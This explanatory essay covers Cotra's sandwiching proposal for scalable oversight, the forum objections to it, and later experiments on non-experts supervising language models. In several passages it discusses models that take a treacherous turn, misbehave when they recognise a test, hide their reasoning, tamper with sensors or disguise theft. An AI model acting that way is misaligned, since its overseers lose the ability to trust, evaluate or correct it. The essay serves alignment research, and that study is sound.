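# Ajeya Cotra's "The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models" and sandwiching experiments

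## What Cotra proposed in 2021

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. In much of the training of current models, people rate a model's outputs, and the training process adjusts the model toward outputs that get high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. Scalable oversight is supervision meant to stay reliable past that point, when the model is more capable than its supervisors.

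In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, that researchers could start practicing how to supervise superhuman AI before it existed. Some existing models could outdo some people at some tasks, or could with the right training, so researchers could have those people try to supervise the models. Cotra was writing in a personal capacity. She said that the idea was not original to her, since people at OpenAI and DeepMind had thought along similar lines, and that her version drew heavily on conversations with Paul Christiano, who had led a project of this kind at OpenAI.

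### GPT-3 as a health adviser

Cotra's main example was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, including a great deal about symptoms and remedies. Cotra thought GPT-3 had the potential to give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook, and its responses to some prompts hinted at this. But the training had not favored good advice over typical advice, so a person who simply typed in a question got a continuation in the style of a random internet user. Cotra compared this to "a strange improv game".

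The model was capable of more than anyone could get out of it. How can people who understand less about illness than the model does get its best advice, and how would they know they had succeeded?

Cotra calls a model narrowly superhuman if it outperforms some reference group of people at a particular task, or could with the right training. For GPT-3 and health advice, that group was Reddit users rather than doctors. Cotra counted models as better than all people only in crisp domains such as games. The health example is now dated. By April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 matched or beat physicians' written answers on HealthBench, a test of responses to medical questions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI noted, however, that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies.

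The obvious remedy for GPT-3's behavior is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. But when the raters know less medicine than the model, RLHF rewards advice that looks right to them, which may not be the best advice available. This is a failure of outer alignment, in which the training signal does not reward what people want. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained model pursues what the signal rewards. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), worrying that training might produce a model with a different objective from the one its designers trained it on.

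Cotra wanted cases where both problems were present, which ruled out some very impressive systems. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, makes moves that top players probably could not even recognize as good. But a computer can score every game exactly as a win or a loss, and with enough training, that score alone brings out the program's full ability. Inner alignment problems might still appear at some scale, but there is hardly an outer alignment problem to study. Giving advice, by contrast, is what Cotra called a fuzzy task, one for which no simple formula or program can score success.

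### A formula for projects, and a paper that came close

Cotra offered a recipe for generating projects and expected others to improve on it. Researchers would pick a fuzzy task, such as summarizing or giving advice, at which a current model plausibly could beat some reference group, for example workers on the gig platform Mechanical Turk. Then they would take three steps:

1. **Reward learning.** Find a training procedure by which the reference group can train the model to do the task better than they could do it themselves, and ideally better than they could even verify unaided.
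2. **Scalability.** Argue or show that the human work would not have to grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, or if each instance of the task took 10 or 100 times longer to evaluate.
3. **Interpretability and robustness.** Study the resulting model and stamp out whatever pathologies have cropped up, such as lying.

She knew of no paper that had done all of this. The nearest was the OpenAI project that Christiano had led. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked with Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries. The researchers showed paid labelers a post with two summaries and asked which was better. From about 65,000 such comparisons they trained a reward model, which gives each summary a score such that the difference between two scores predicts the odds that a labeler prefers one to the other. Finally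 they used reinforcement learning to train a language model toward high scores, with a penalty for straying from its starting point. For a post x and a summary y the full reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π_RL is the probability that the model in training gives to the summary, and π_SFT is the probability that the starting model gives to it. The starting model had learned by imitating human summaries. A larger β keeps the two models closer together.

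In 61% of comparisons, labelers preferred the summary by a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the Reddit user's own. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Part of the advantage came from the longer summaries that models trained this way wrote. With length held constant, labelers still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time.

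Cotra credited the paper with the easier half of reward learning. The model's summaries were better than the human-written ones, but they were not really too hard for the labelers to judge, since anyone can check a summary of a short post by reading the post. She saw one modest exception in the team's work with its labelers. The team trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work, and so got better judgments than naive rating would have given. Labelers ended up agreeing with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

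The paper offered less support for scalability. Cotra found no explicit argument for it, though the method was general enough that it might carry over to harder tasks, especially if people broke those tasks into parts. Stiennon and colleagues did find that the reward model's accuracy rose by about 1.1% when they doubled the data and about 1.8% when they doubled the model size. But these results don't show how much human labor a harder task would need, and even this one had taken thousands of labeler hours.

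The researchers also tested for pathologies by deliberately optimizing some models too hard against an early version of the reward model. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences. Cotra noted that at that extreme the summaries became repetitive or offensive. The penalty in the formula above guards against this by keeping the model close to its starting point, but it does not fix the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues suggested future work on the harder problem of tasks where people cannot easily evaluate the output.

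### Sandwiching

The trouble with that harder problem is knowing whether a method has worked. If the raters can't judge the answers, their approval proves little. Cotra's solution was to choose a task on which the model sits between two groups of people, non-experts who are less capable than it and experts who are more capable. The non-experts supervise, and the experts supply the standard. She called this sandwiching. With a coding model it would go like this:

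1. Researchers fine-tune the model (train it further, on a narrower task) to write short functions that solve simple puzzles, using demonstrations and feedback from expert software engineers. This shows what the model can do under good supervision.
2. They then look for a process that people who cannot code, or who could not solve the puzzles, can use to train the model on the same task.
3. They compare the results. The closer the non-experts' version comes to the experts' version, the better the process.

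Cotra gave two more examples. In one, experts in economics or physics would train a model to answer long questions in their field, and people who know very little about the field would then try to match the result. In the other, people fluent in English and French would train a translation model, and people who speak only one of the languages and have at most a dictionary for the other would try to match the result.

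A convenient score for such experiments is the gap recovered, which is the share of the difference between unaided non-expert and expert performance that a method closes. If non-experts alone answered 40% of questions correctly and experts 90%, a method that raised the non-experts to 70% would recover three fifths of the gap.

Non-experts would need help, and Cotra guessed at four ways researchers could provide it. They could train other models to explain technical terms or to find and summarize relevant papers. They could break a problem into pieces and divide these among many people. They could get the model to justify its decisions in terms its overseers understand, perhaps through debate, in which models argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides. They could also train the human workers better and find ways to separate their good judgments from their mistakes. Cotra acknowledged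 that the models of 2021 might be too weak for much of this. In that case, she thought more projects like the Reddit one would still be worth doing while the models improved.

The clearest statement of the design's central rule came in the comments, where John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote that the experts must be completely absent from the training process and that none of their data may enter it. He expected many readers to miss this. Cotra agreed and said that she should have stressed it more. The expert-trained model in step 1 is therefore used only for comparison. The experiment stands in for a situation in which a model is better than everyone at a task and no experts remain to consult, so success with a method that relies on experts, even unintentionally, is no evidence that the method would work there. Cotra hoped that methods that followed the rule would keep working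 in that situation, and sketched some ways to check. The rule also means that the researchers should not build their own knowledge of the subject into the procedure. In practice, it is hard to say what counts as expert help. An assistant that fetches physics papers is passing on the work of physicists, and the language model itself learned from text that experts wrote.

### Which projects count

Much ordinary AI development also makes models more useful, so Cotra gave four tests for distinguishing her proposal from it. She treated the distinction as a matter of degree. A project counts more when it is less obvious how to align the model to the task.

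Cotra proposed that a project should probably start from an existing large model, well above a billion parameters and preferably a generative one like GPT-3, in which researchers have noticed unused knowledge or skill. The project should not make the model bigger. Training GPT-4 would not count, because it adds raw capability and because predicting the next piece of text is about as far from a fuzzy goal as a training signal can get. The project should also involve human feedback, since a task that a model can master without any is probably not fuzzy enough. Self-driving cars mostly fail this criterion, because simple measures, such as the distance to other cars and the smoothness of acceleration, seemed to her adequate for training a driver. Finally, the result should be useful, or at least have the potential to become a product with some further engineering. Cotra thought that if nobody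 would value the result, the alignment problem was probably too easy.

Sandwiching passes the tests, but it is a strange way to build a product because it withholds expert help during training. A company that wanted a good coding model would hire engineers to help train it.

### How this was meant to reduce risk

Cotra argued that the work would be useful practice for supervising models more capable than nearly all humans in nearly all domains, which people will eventually want to do. Engineering fields tend to progress by building prototypes of what they eventually want. Starting early would also make researchers more likely to encounter serious problems while models are too weak to do catastrophic harm. She was thinking mainly of the treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well while it is weak or watched and harmfully once it can get away with it. One of the main objections to her proposal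 became that sandwiching might not bear on this problem at all.

Cotra described three more specific ways the work could lower risk. The most mundane was by building know-how about which human judges to select, how to train them, how to word the questions and combine the answers, and what software makes the process quick. She thought most of this know-how would develop anyway, but that having it sooner and in better form would help if time turned out to be short. Another was by making the models more useful. If researchers get each generation of models to be as useful as it can be on fuzzy tasks, people will enter the next stage with better forecasts, policy advice and research assistance, including help with alignment research.

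The last route was the chance of finding or testing a lasting solution. Theorists mostly look for methods that would work even if models generalize from their training in the worst possible way. Such a method may not exist, but another may still work given how models actually generalize, and only experiments would reveal it. Cotra estimated that this route accounted for between a third and three quarters of the total value, so at least a quarter would remain even if the work never produced a lasting solution.

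She compared the proposal with the three kinds of alignment research then common:

- **Conceptual research**, the pen-and-paper work of Christiano and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cotra expected her kind of project to feel more tractable to most people, and funders and reviewers would find it easier to tell whether a given paper was progress.
- **Small artificial demonstrations**, such as showing in a simple game how a program exploits its reward. Lessons from large models on real tasks seemed to her more likely to carry over to stronger systems, because researchers would have to face the messy details.
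- **Mainstream safety research** on interpretability and robustness. This often uses large models, but it pays no special attention to models that know more than their overseers, and many of the people in it have goals other than preventing catastrophe.

Cotra offered these comparisons as guesses. As of March 2021, no one had carried out a full project of the kind she described.

### From a post to a grant program

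Cotra thought the work's most important advantage might be its room to grow. Every new model brings new fuzzy tasks, so the work could absorb a constant share of all machine learning activity, perhaps 1% or 5%. It also requires fewer rare talents than theory does. Much of it is software engineering, managing contractors and common-sense problem-solving, and Cotra thought a strong software engineer could retrain in 6 to 12 months and work under a lead researcher. However, only a few organizations offered such jobs.

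Cotra wrote that her employer, Open Philanthropy, was "very uncertain whether to prioritize this" and was not seeking grant applications. Its position shifted within months. In August it asked Alignment Forum readers to comment on a draft call for proposals, in *Provide feedback on Open Philanthropy's AI alignment RFP*, and the final version appeared on the forum on October 28, 2021, as *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*.

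Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million over up to two years for work with deep learning systems. It covered four directions: measuring risks, interpretability, truthful and honest AI, and techniques for enhancing human feedback. The last addressed what Open Philanthropy called inadequate human feedback, the possibility that the consequences of advanced systems' actions will be too difficult or time-consuming for people to evaluate.

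Cotra described that direction in detail in *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, using a sharper example than the health one. A model trained to maximize profit might learn to steal. Human raters would penalize blatant theft, but a capable model could still enter financial contracts so convoluted that no rater recognizes them as theft. Raters could penalize everything they don't understand, but that would make the model much less valuable, and developers who train on profit alone may outcompete the cautious ones.

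Cotra asked for ways to solve this problem without training for outcomes such as profit. Helper models might point out flaws and contradictions in another model's statements. Raters might answer several smaller questions instead of one big one. Automated checks might discard judgments that were probably wrong. She also suggested training a model on judgments people reached after one minute, ten minutes and an hour of thought, then testing whether it could predict what they would conclude after five hours.

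Cotra was especially interested in projects where non-expert raters would evaluate legal or medical advice, programming or physics. Such projects would include the non-expert half of a sandwiching experiment, but the description did not require the other half, a comparison with experts. An applicant could therefore win a grant for improving feedback without running the test she had designed in March.

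In April 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended grants that now total about $16.6 million, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022). Seven of the named recipients worked on human feedback, including Samuel Bowman of New York University, who led the first sandwiching experiment later that year.

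## Objections to the proposal and the replies

### The treacherous turn

Both non-experts and experts would approve of a model that gives helpful answers only because it knows it is in training. The method used to train it would score well in a sandwiching experiment, but the model could still take a treacherous turn later.

Cotra's own list of objections began with treachery, and she did not claim to have an answer. She called it a weakness that her projects weren't designed to expose treachery, and she was very uncertain how much they would help with it. But she thought her proposal was not much worse than the alternatives in this respect, because only some of the conceptual research aimed at a lasting solution, and nobody knew whether it would succeed. She also attributed a significant share of the total risk to mundane failures of outer alignment and to avoidable errors. Finally, she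 expected "mini-treachery" to appear before the full-blown kind, so researchers with experience of large models could seek out the domains where it was most likely and study it there.

Milder cases have since appeared. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research found in 2025 that models often mentioned the evaluation in their written reasoning and misbehaved more when researchers removed their awareness of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the test. It also cites a contrary 2026 finding that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on their behavior.

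Cotra's forecast that weaker forms would come first looks right so far. But these findings came from tests of the models' own behavior, and sandwiching still cannot catch a model that behaves well for both groups. If a model can tell that it is in an experiment, a good score is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

### Looking inside the model

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commented on a draft of Cotra's post in early March 2021. Yudkowsky liked the GPT-3 example but thought it called for different research. GPT-3 had a great store of medical knowledge, and no one knew where in the model it was or how to make the model apply it. He had more hope for trying to find that knowledge than for asking "What external forces can we apply to this solid black box". Training on human ratings is one such force. It changes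 the model's outputs, but the trainers learn little about what produced them. Yudkowsky wrote that "we are all immediately dead" if models are still this opaque when they become superhuman.

He thought that seeing some of a model's thoughts would also help with treachery, by providing a few warning signs. These would stop working once a model could hide both its thoughts and its intention to hide them. But that takes more capability than manipulating people through outward behavior, so the warnings would last longer than those based on behavior alone. Hubinger wanted to use the same tools earlier, during training, to keep a deceptive model from forming at all. He argued that once a model is actively trying to trick researchers, it is too late. Cotra said this made her more positive about the idea, though she was wary of selecting models for looking good on the tools.

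Cotra changed the draft's central question from how to train GPT-3 with demonstrations and feedback from people who understood less than it did to how to get the model's best advice by any method. In response to Yudkowsky, she also added the caveat about inner alignment to her Go example and presented her recipe for projects as only one possible formulation. She did not adopt "transparency" as the slogan because the word made her think of tools resembling neuroscience, which she doubted would work when people lack the concepts the model is using.

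Yudkowsky regarded sandwiching as a separate project, and in some ways a much more ambitious one. It interested him because researchers could try to build a system that doesn't fool easily fooled people while it is still too weak to fool more discerning people, who could then judge whether the method had worked. He added that this check works only if researchers don't try too many times or use too capable a system. Cotra's draft had said that most people at MIRI probably considered such work very unpromising or harmful. After Yudkowsky objected, she described his view as "cautious relative optimism" compared with other alignment work outside MIRI, and he endorsed the description.

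Hubinger worried mainly about wasted effort, because he thought getting GPT-3 to give good medical advice would take a lot of work specific to medicine, and a team that had to produce something useful could not try many techniques quickly. He preferred that researchers work directly on getting GPT-3 to answer truthfully. Cotra replied that usefulness was only a sign that a team had chosen a hard enough problem, and that researchers should skip the polishing a product needs. She also feared that a call for honesty would mostly attract work on errors people can already notice, and so miss the case where the model knows more than they do.

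Hubinger said he hadn't considered this and was now more convinced that the proposal was a good idea. He and Cotra also agreed that the summarization project by Stiennon and colleagues was the right sort of work, because it had skipped obvious steps toward a product, such as collecting demonstrations from expert writers. But Hubinger still expected Cotra's pitch to produce "a lot of useless product engineering". By then, they disagreed more about what other people would do after reading the post than about which research was good.

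### The lawyer and the business owner

John Wentworth objected that human feedback rewards what looks good. A person who asks a model to design a fusion power generator may not think to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. The person would then approve the design, and training would reinforce it. He therefore expected any project that judged its success entirely by human feedback to be useless at best. At worst, it would do harm, because outputs optimized to look good to people would also look good to investors.

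He exempted sandwiching from this, since experts check the results, and called it the most promising part of the post. But he gave an 80% chance that no one could solve the problem in a way that works across domains without major conceptual progress on outer alignment. Cotra agreed that outputs that only look good are a major problem. She doubted that projects that ignored it would be the most impressive, because she thought a successful sandwiching result would impress machine learning researchers more. As for the difficulty, she said few people had tried and the problem might be anywhere from pretty easy to very hard.

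Wentworth answered that people had been trying to solve this kind of problem for centuries. For example, a business owner who needs a contract knows roughly what it should achieve but knows no law, while the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. The owner plays the non-expert and the lawyer plays the model. The standard of comparison is an owner who is also an expert in contract law, and Wentworth expected that owner to get a much better contract. He had seen the same thing at technology companies, where a product designer who can code does far better than a designer and an engineer working together, and with mortgages, where a well-meaning salesman can't make up for a customer's ignorance. In a later post he added that such problems still have no good general solution, even though there is plenty of money in solving them.

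Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert. That would be too expensive in practice, but iterated amplification, a method associated with Christiano, might achieve something similar. In this method, many copies of an overseer (in practice, models trained to imitate one) each work on a small piece of a question. A model is then trained to reproduce the group's answers, and copies of that model form the next, more capable group.

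Wentworth objected that using many non-experts supplies more people, which is not the same as giving one person more time. Shah agreed that he had been speaking loosely. The argument needs only the claim that a large team of non-experts could together match an expert. Cotra illustrated this claim with a search for a house. One copy of her could check the safety of one neighborhood, another its prices, and others could combine the reports until a single copy had a shortlist to choose from. Wentworth said that this assumed problems can be split up. Cotra agreed, and said that the question that must be split into manageable parts is how good the AI's proposed action is. Christiano wrote that such a group would resemble one person thinking for a long time if all went well, but that nobody knew whether it would.

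The work of checking the contract is harder to divide than the house search. A buyer knows from the start that safety and price matter, so the search splits easily. The business owner can ask what happens if a supplier delivers late, and a thousand copies can pursue the details, but the dangerous gaps are those the owner never thought to ask about. Knowing which questions to ask is a large part of the lawyer's expertise. Clauses also interact, so each can look fine to the copy that checks it while the whole contract fails. Splitting up the problem therefore doesn't answer Wentworth's case by itself. The owner would also need help finding the missing questions, perhaps from a second model rewarded for exposing what the first left out.

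But the case supports a weaker conclusion than the one Wentworth drew. Lawyers are expensive, so hardly any owner has asked one ten thousand questions or paid several to attack each other's drafts line by line. Models make both cheap. Wentworth also compared the ordinary owner with the best possible one, whereas a sandwiching experiment can show partial progress, such as a method that closes half the gap.

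In 2022 Wentworth offered more direct evidence against splitting problems up. Ought, a research organization, had given people programming puzzles to solve in relay. Each person worked for about five minutes and left notes in a shared document for the next. A participant told him that people mostly spent their time catching up on the notes and repeating work, until someone ignored the document and solved the whole puzzle alone. Wentworth said Ought's own write-up basically matched this account.

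One commenter replied that sandwiching doesn't depend on splitting problems up, because it can test any method of helping non-experts. Shah argued that copies of one person would have less office politics than a real organization and could improve their way of working over time. Wentworth then granted that a small team of copies of himself would do far better than he would alone, but he remained skeptical of very large teams, which Shah's hope for the business owner relies on.

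### Hidden knowledge and contested values

Alignment researcher Abram Demski asked whether GPT-3 had any expertise to bring out. It might have an accurate picture of medicine but add the mistakes of whichever internet user it was imitating, in which case training could remove those mistakes. Or it might have learned a jumble of things people say about illness, with nothing to distinguish the true ones. Then someone would have to supply the truth from outside, and the project "would be basically doomed". Demski guessed that GPT-3 was somewhere between these extremes.

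Demski also disliked the word "narrowly", because if GPT-3 knew more medicine than the average person, it probably knew more chemistry and politics too. Cotra agreed that the term was awkward and said she was looking for a better one. She restated the aim as finding tasks where a model's poor performance seems to come mostly from misalignment rather than a lack of ability, and Demski preferred this version. It makes the target clearer, but neither could say how much GPT-3 knew.

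When a sandwiching experiment fails, either the method was poor or the model lacked the knowledge the task required. Cotra's expert-trained model helps to show which, but imperfectly, because the experts' demonstrations may have added knowledge the model previously lacked.

Charlie Steiner, a commenter, raised a different problem with using expert answers as the standard. On medical questions, non-experts usually want the answer a good doctor would give. On moral questions, experts disagree among themselves, and experts and non-experts may want different things without either group being mistaken. If most of the non-experts opposed abortion and most of the experts supported a right to it, a method that turned the non-experts' feedback into the experts' answers would count as a success, yet the non-experts would have good reason to reject it. Steiner then imagined applying the same method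 to the experts and getting an argument for legalizing infanticide, and asked whether they would have to accept that as better moral judgment than their own.

Cotra thought the important distinction was whether evaluators could tell what was going on, and doubted that it was whether a question was moral. She thought moral and medical advice would call for similar techniques. Wentworth argued that the values most important for avoiding disaster are so obvious that people rarely think of them as moral questions. One example is not giving a user a heart attack in the hope that he falls on the button for positive feedback. Wentworth thought that if an AI had difficulty only with the questions that divide ethicists, most of the problem would already be solved. Steiner accepted this as a rough correlation but did not think that training a model to discuss ethics well would produce such an AI.

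Wentworth may be right about which values matter most for survival, but his reply doesn't make sandwiching work on contested questions, because sandwiching needs a task on which the non-experts would accept the experts' answer if they understood it.

### Profit and the pace of AI

Some readers might object that Cotra's proposal is ordinary product development labeled as safety research. She replied that companies look for the easiest profitable tasks, often ones where imitating people is good enough, and use shortcuts specific to each field, while her projects would look for difficult tasks and general methods. She guessed that all work with human demonstrations and feedback received at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that little of it was meant to go beyond what people can judge. She thought even the summarization paper might have appeared a year or so later if Christiano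 had not led the work out of concern about long-term risk.

Later events partly support her. A review on the forum about 20 months later observed that a small industry had grown up around RLHF, the part of her proposal that makes better products, but that people had done little sandwiching, the part that handicaps the overseers.

A related objection is that the work would speed up AI by showing investors what models can do. Cotra replied that the world was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, roughly 100 times what it spent on the kind of alignment work she proposed. A dollar spent on that work would therefore have to attract about $100 of other investment to increase AI spending by the same percentage as it increased alignment spending. She thought this unlikely given that investors were already excited, and she wasn't fully convinced that faster AI would be bad overall. Still,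 she conceded that impressive demonstrations attract more money than written arguments do, and said the objection somewhat reduced her enthusiasm, largely out of deference to people who worried about it more.

Ben Pace, who selected the post for the forum's curated list, was not persuaded, because he thought people concerned about AI risk had achieved hundredfold effects before. The argument returned after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work at OpenAI by arguing that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time and that others would have developed it anyway. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as roughly $10 billion of investment, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. If the research behind it cost $100 million or less,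 the effect relative to that cost would reach Cotra's threshold.

Christiano disputed the attribution. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that was easy to use, and that ordinary training on good dialogues would have had a similar effect. He also thought people had underestimated the existing models and would soon have realized it. In a footnote he added later, he made what he called a wild guess that his work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

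Neither man could measure what would have happened otherwise. But the dispute shows a weakness in Cotra's ratio, because it describes the average dollar and a single popular product could account for most of the effect. The objection applies mainly to RLHF in general, and much less to sandwiching.

### Past the level of experts

Cotra assumed that methods developed while experts can still outdo the model would probably keep working after it overtakes them. She saw no particular reason for them to fail when a model goes from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better, provided that the methods don't rely on the experts' knowledge and have already worked in several domains and for overseers at several levels of ability.

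She suggested ways to test this with a model that picks stocks better than any analyst:

- **Equal help for both groups.** Researchers could give hedge fund analysts and ordinary people the same assistance and have each group train a model. If the assistance does its job, the two models should behave alike. They might also behave alike because both groups had made the same mistake.
- **Hindsight.** Researchers could train another model on what the stocks actually did over the following year and compare. Cotra wanted outcomes used this way only as a check during research. Strongly superhuman systems might tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure results.
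- **Inspection.** Researchers could develop tools that let professional Go players learn new ideas from AlphaGo Zero, then let analysts use similar tools on the stock picker.

Yudkowsky commented that the assumption that a method that works on current models will also work on much more powerful ones must be hedged very carefully "on pain of undignified planetary extinction". The method might have worked only because the model was too weak to understand human psychology in detail, or because training optimized only weakly for high ratings. It might also depend on test conditions resembling the training conditions, which would no longer be true once a powerful system had begun to change the world around it. He didn't consider the experiments useless, but he wanted authors to list explicitly the conditions in their experiment that the result might depend on.

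His examples are a problem for Cotra's argument because a model could cross any of these thresholds while its test scores rise smoothly. Her argument is strongest for the small step she described, from just below the best experts to just above them. It is much weaker for a system far beyond them, which may also rely on concepts that people could not learn even with years of study.

In 2022 Cotra published a post arguing that training powerful models on human feedback would probably lead to an AI takeover unless developers took specific countermeasures. When a reader asked whether she had given up on her earlier proposal, she replied that she was "still fairly optimistic about sandwiching". She explained that the new post deliberately considered only naive safety efforts. She said that careful versions of debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling, in which models trained on human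 feedback help people evaluate the next model, might make a significant difference, and that sandwiching was a way to test them.

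## Experiments with human non-experts

### The first test

Anthropic ran the first sandwiching experiment. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) set out to show that Cotra's design was workable. They needed tasks on which non-experts do badly alone, a model still makes many mistakes, and the same non-experts improve when they can consult the model.

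The researchers chose two sets of four-choice questions. MMLU collects exam questions from high-school to professional level, many of which require specialized knowledge. QuALITY tests comprehension of stories about 5,000 words long. Reading one normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but the researchers allowed only five, so participants had to rely on the model to find what they needed.

The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, trained with RLHF to be helpful. Participants could oversee it only by chatting with it. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the assistant's help and a different 100 without it. They could ask it anything and restart the conversation if they suspected it had told them something false.

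In each group, one person working alone did far better than the other four and better than the model (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY). The researchers excluded both, because they were hardly non-experts relative to this model. The averages for the remaining four were:

| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best result) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
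| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The gap recovered is

(assisted − unaided) / (expert − unaided)

Bowman and colleagues did not calculate it, but their averages give 18.2/32.8, or about 55%, on MMLU and 28.2/44.9, or about 63%, on QuALITY.

Both figures are rough because they depend on rough expert scores. The 90% for MMLU is the test creators' guess at how a committee of experts would score. The 93.5% for QuALITY comes from people who had no time limit, so an "expert" is just someone who has read the story. The formula also gives participants credit for what the model could do without them. Copying the model's best answers would have recovered 26% of the gap on MMLU and 41% on QuALITY.

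The experiment was also easier than the one Cotra had described. Participants only used the model to answer questions, and nobody trained it. Bowman and colleagues argued that success without training is nearly as good evidence as success with it, since developers could later train the model on the answers people reached. The experiment used an answer key instead of experts, so there was no expert-supervised model to compare with.

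The most serious departure was that participants saw the correct answer after each question, which broke the rule that no expert data may enter the process. The researchers showed the answers so that participants could find out which strategies worked, and they doubted that anyone learned much about such varied subjects this way. Accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work. But the researchers acknowledged that showing the answers removed a central difficulty of oversight, which is deciding without outside help whether a method is reliable enough to use.

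Even with the answers, participants were poor at judging how confident to be. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, which was more than their accuracy justified. The researchers also combined the four participants' answers, giving more weight to confident ones. On the 84 MMLU questions where this combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

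### Judging the model or deferring to it

Participants reported several ways of testing the assistant. On MMLU they learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. Some asked about each answer choice in a separate conversation and looked for inconsistencies. On QuALITY they asked for quotations and searched the story for them.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggested a simpler explanation for much of the gain on MMLU. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

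Suppose a person takes a test of 100 four-choice questions. They know 40 of the answers and guess the other 60, getting 15 right by luck, for a score of 55. A model scores 60 on the same test. If the person answers the 40 they know and copies the model on the rest, and if what the two know is independent, the model gets 36 of those 60 right and the combined score is 76. This is higher than either score alone, even though the person hasn't evaluated any of the model's answers. If experts would score 90, this method recovers 60% of the gap between the person's score alone and the experts' score.

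Bowman's MMLU averages fit this account. A person who scores 57.2% by knowing some answers and guessing the rest knows about 43 in 100. The assistant also scored 57.2% when asked directly, so a person who deferred to it on the other 57 questions would score about 75.6%. The participants scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because the calculation ignores that people and models tend to find the same questions easy and that people often half-know an answer. But it shows that participants could have achieved the MMLU result without any skill at judging the model.

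The transcripts offer some further support. In *Confirmation Bias*, a conference version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reported that participants sent an average of 4.52 messages on MMLU questions they got right and 5.60 on those they got wrong. They did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. We would expect this if people answered easy questions themselves, but it doesn't show that questioning the model was useless, because hard questions would produce longer conversations and more mistakes even if questioning helped.

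QuALITY showed no such pattern, where participants could not already know the answers but could check the assistant's quotations against the story. The QuALITY result is therefore the better evidence that people were really overseeing the model.

Deference can be a sensible policy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) proposes a deliberate version, which uses an AI's ratings when it is confident and people's ratings when it is not, since people do better on those cases. But the human contribution shrinks as models improve, and would disappear if the model already knew everything the person knew. If the model in the example scored 95 instead of 60, deference would raise the score to 97, and the person would have no way to find the three remaining errors.

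### Two experiments that found no advantage

Recchia's team then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban (an artificial language), and each had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5. The instructions included the strategies that Bowman's participants had found useful. People scored 55% before consulting the model and 71% afterward. The model alone scored 75%, so people lost more by rejecting its correct answers than they gained by rejecting its wrong ones.

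Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, and the planned tests showed no significant benefit. In an additional analysis, however, they were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer even though the model had given the wrong one when asked directly. In 40 of these, the participant had noticed contradictions in the model's replies, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Some participants therefore oversaw the model successfully, though errors would be harder to catch in a model that didn't contradict itself.

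The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time (in fact, 75%). Half of them also got a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. This group scored 73%, and the group without the list scored 74%.

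Both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. One participant reasoned that nothing they had found disputed the AI's answer, so it had to be correct. The lists were part of the problem, since specialists judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions for the questions it had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

Ten other people did the same task with web searches and no AI, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them outscored all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others did worse than nearly everyone. The group was too small and too separate from the randomized groups to show that people do better without the model. But its average score makes it hard to credit GPT-4's answers with much of the other groups' success.

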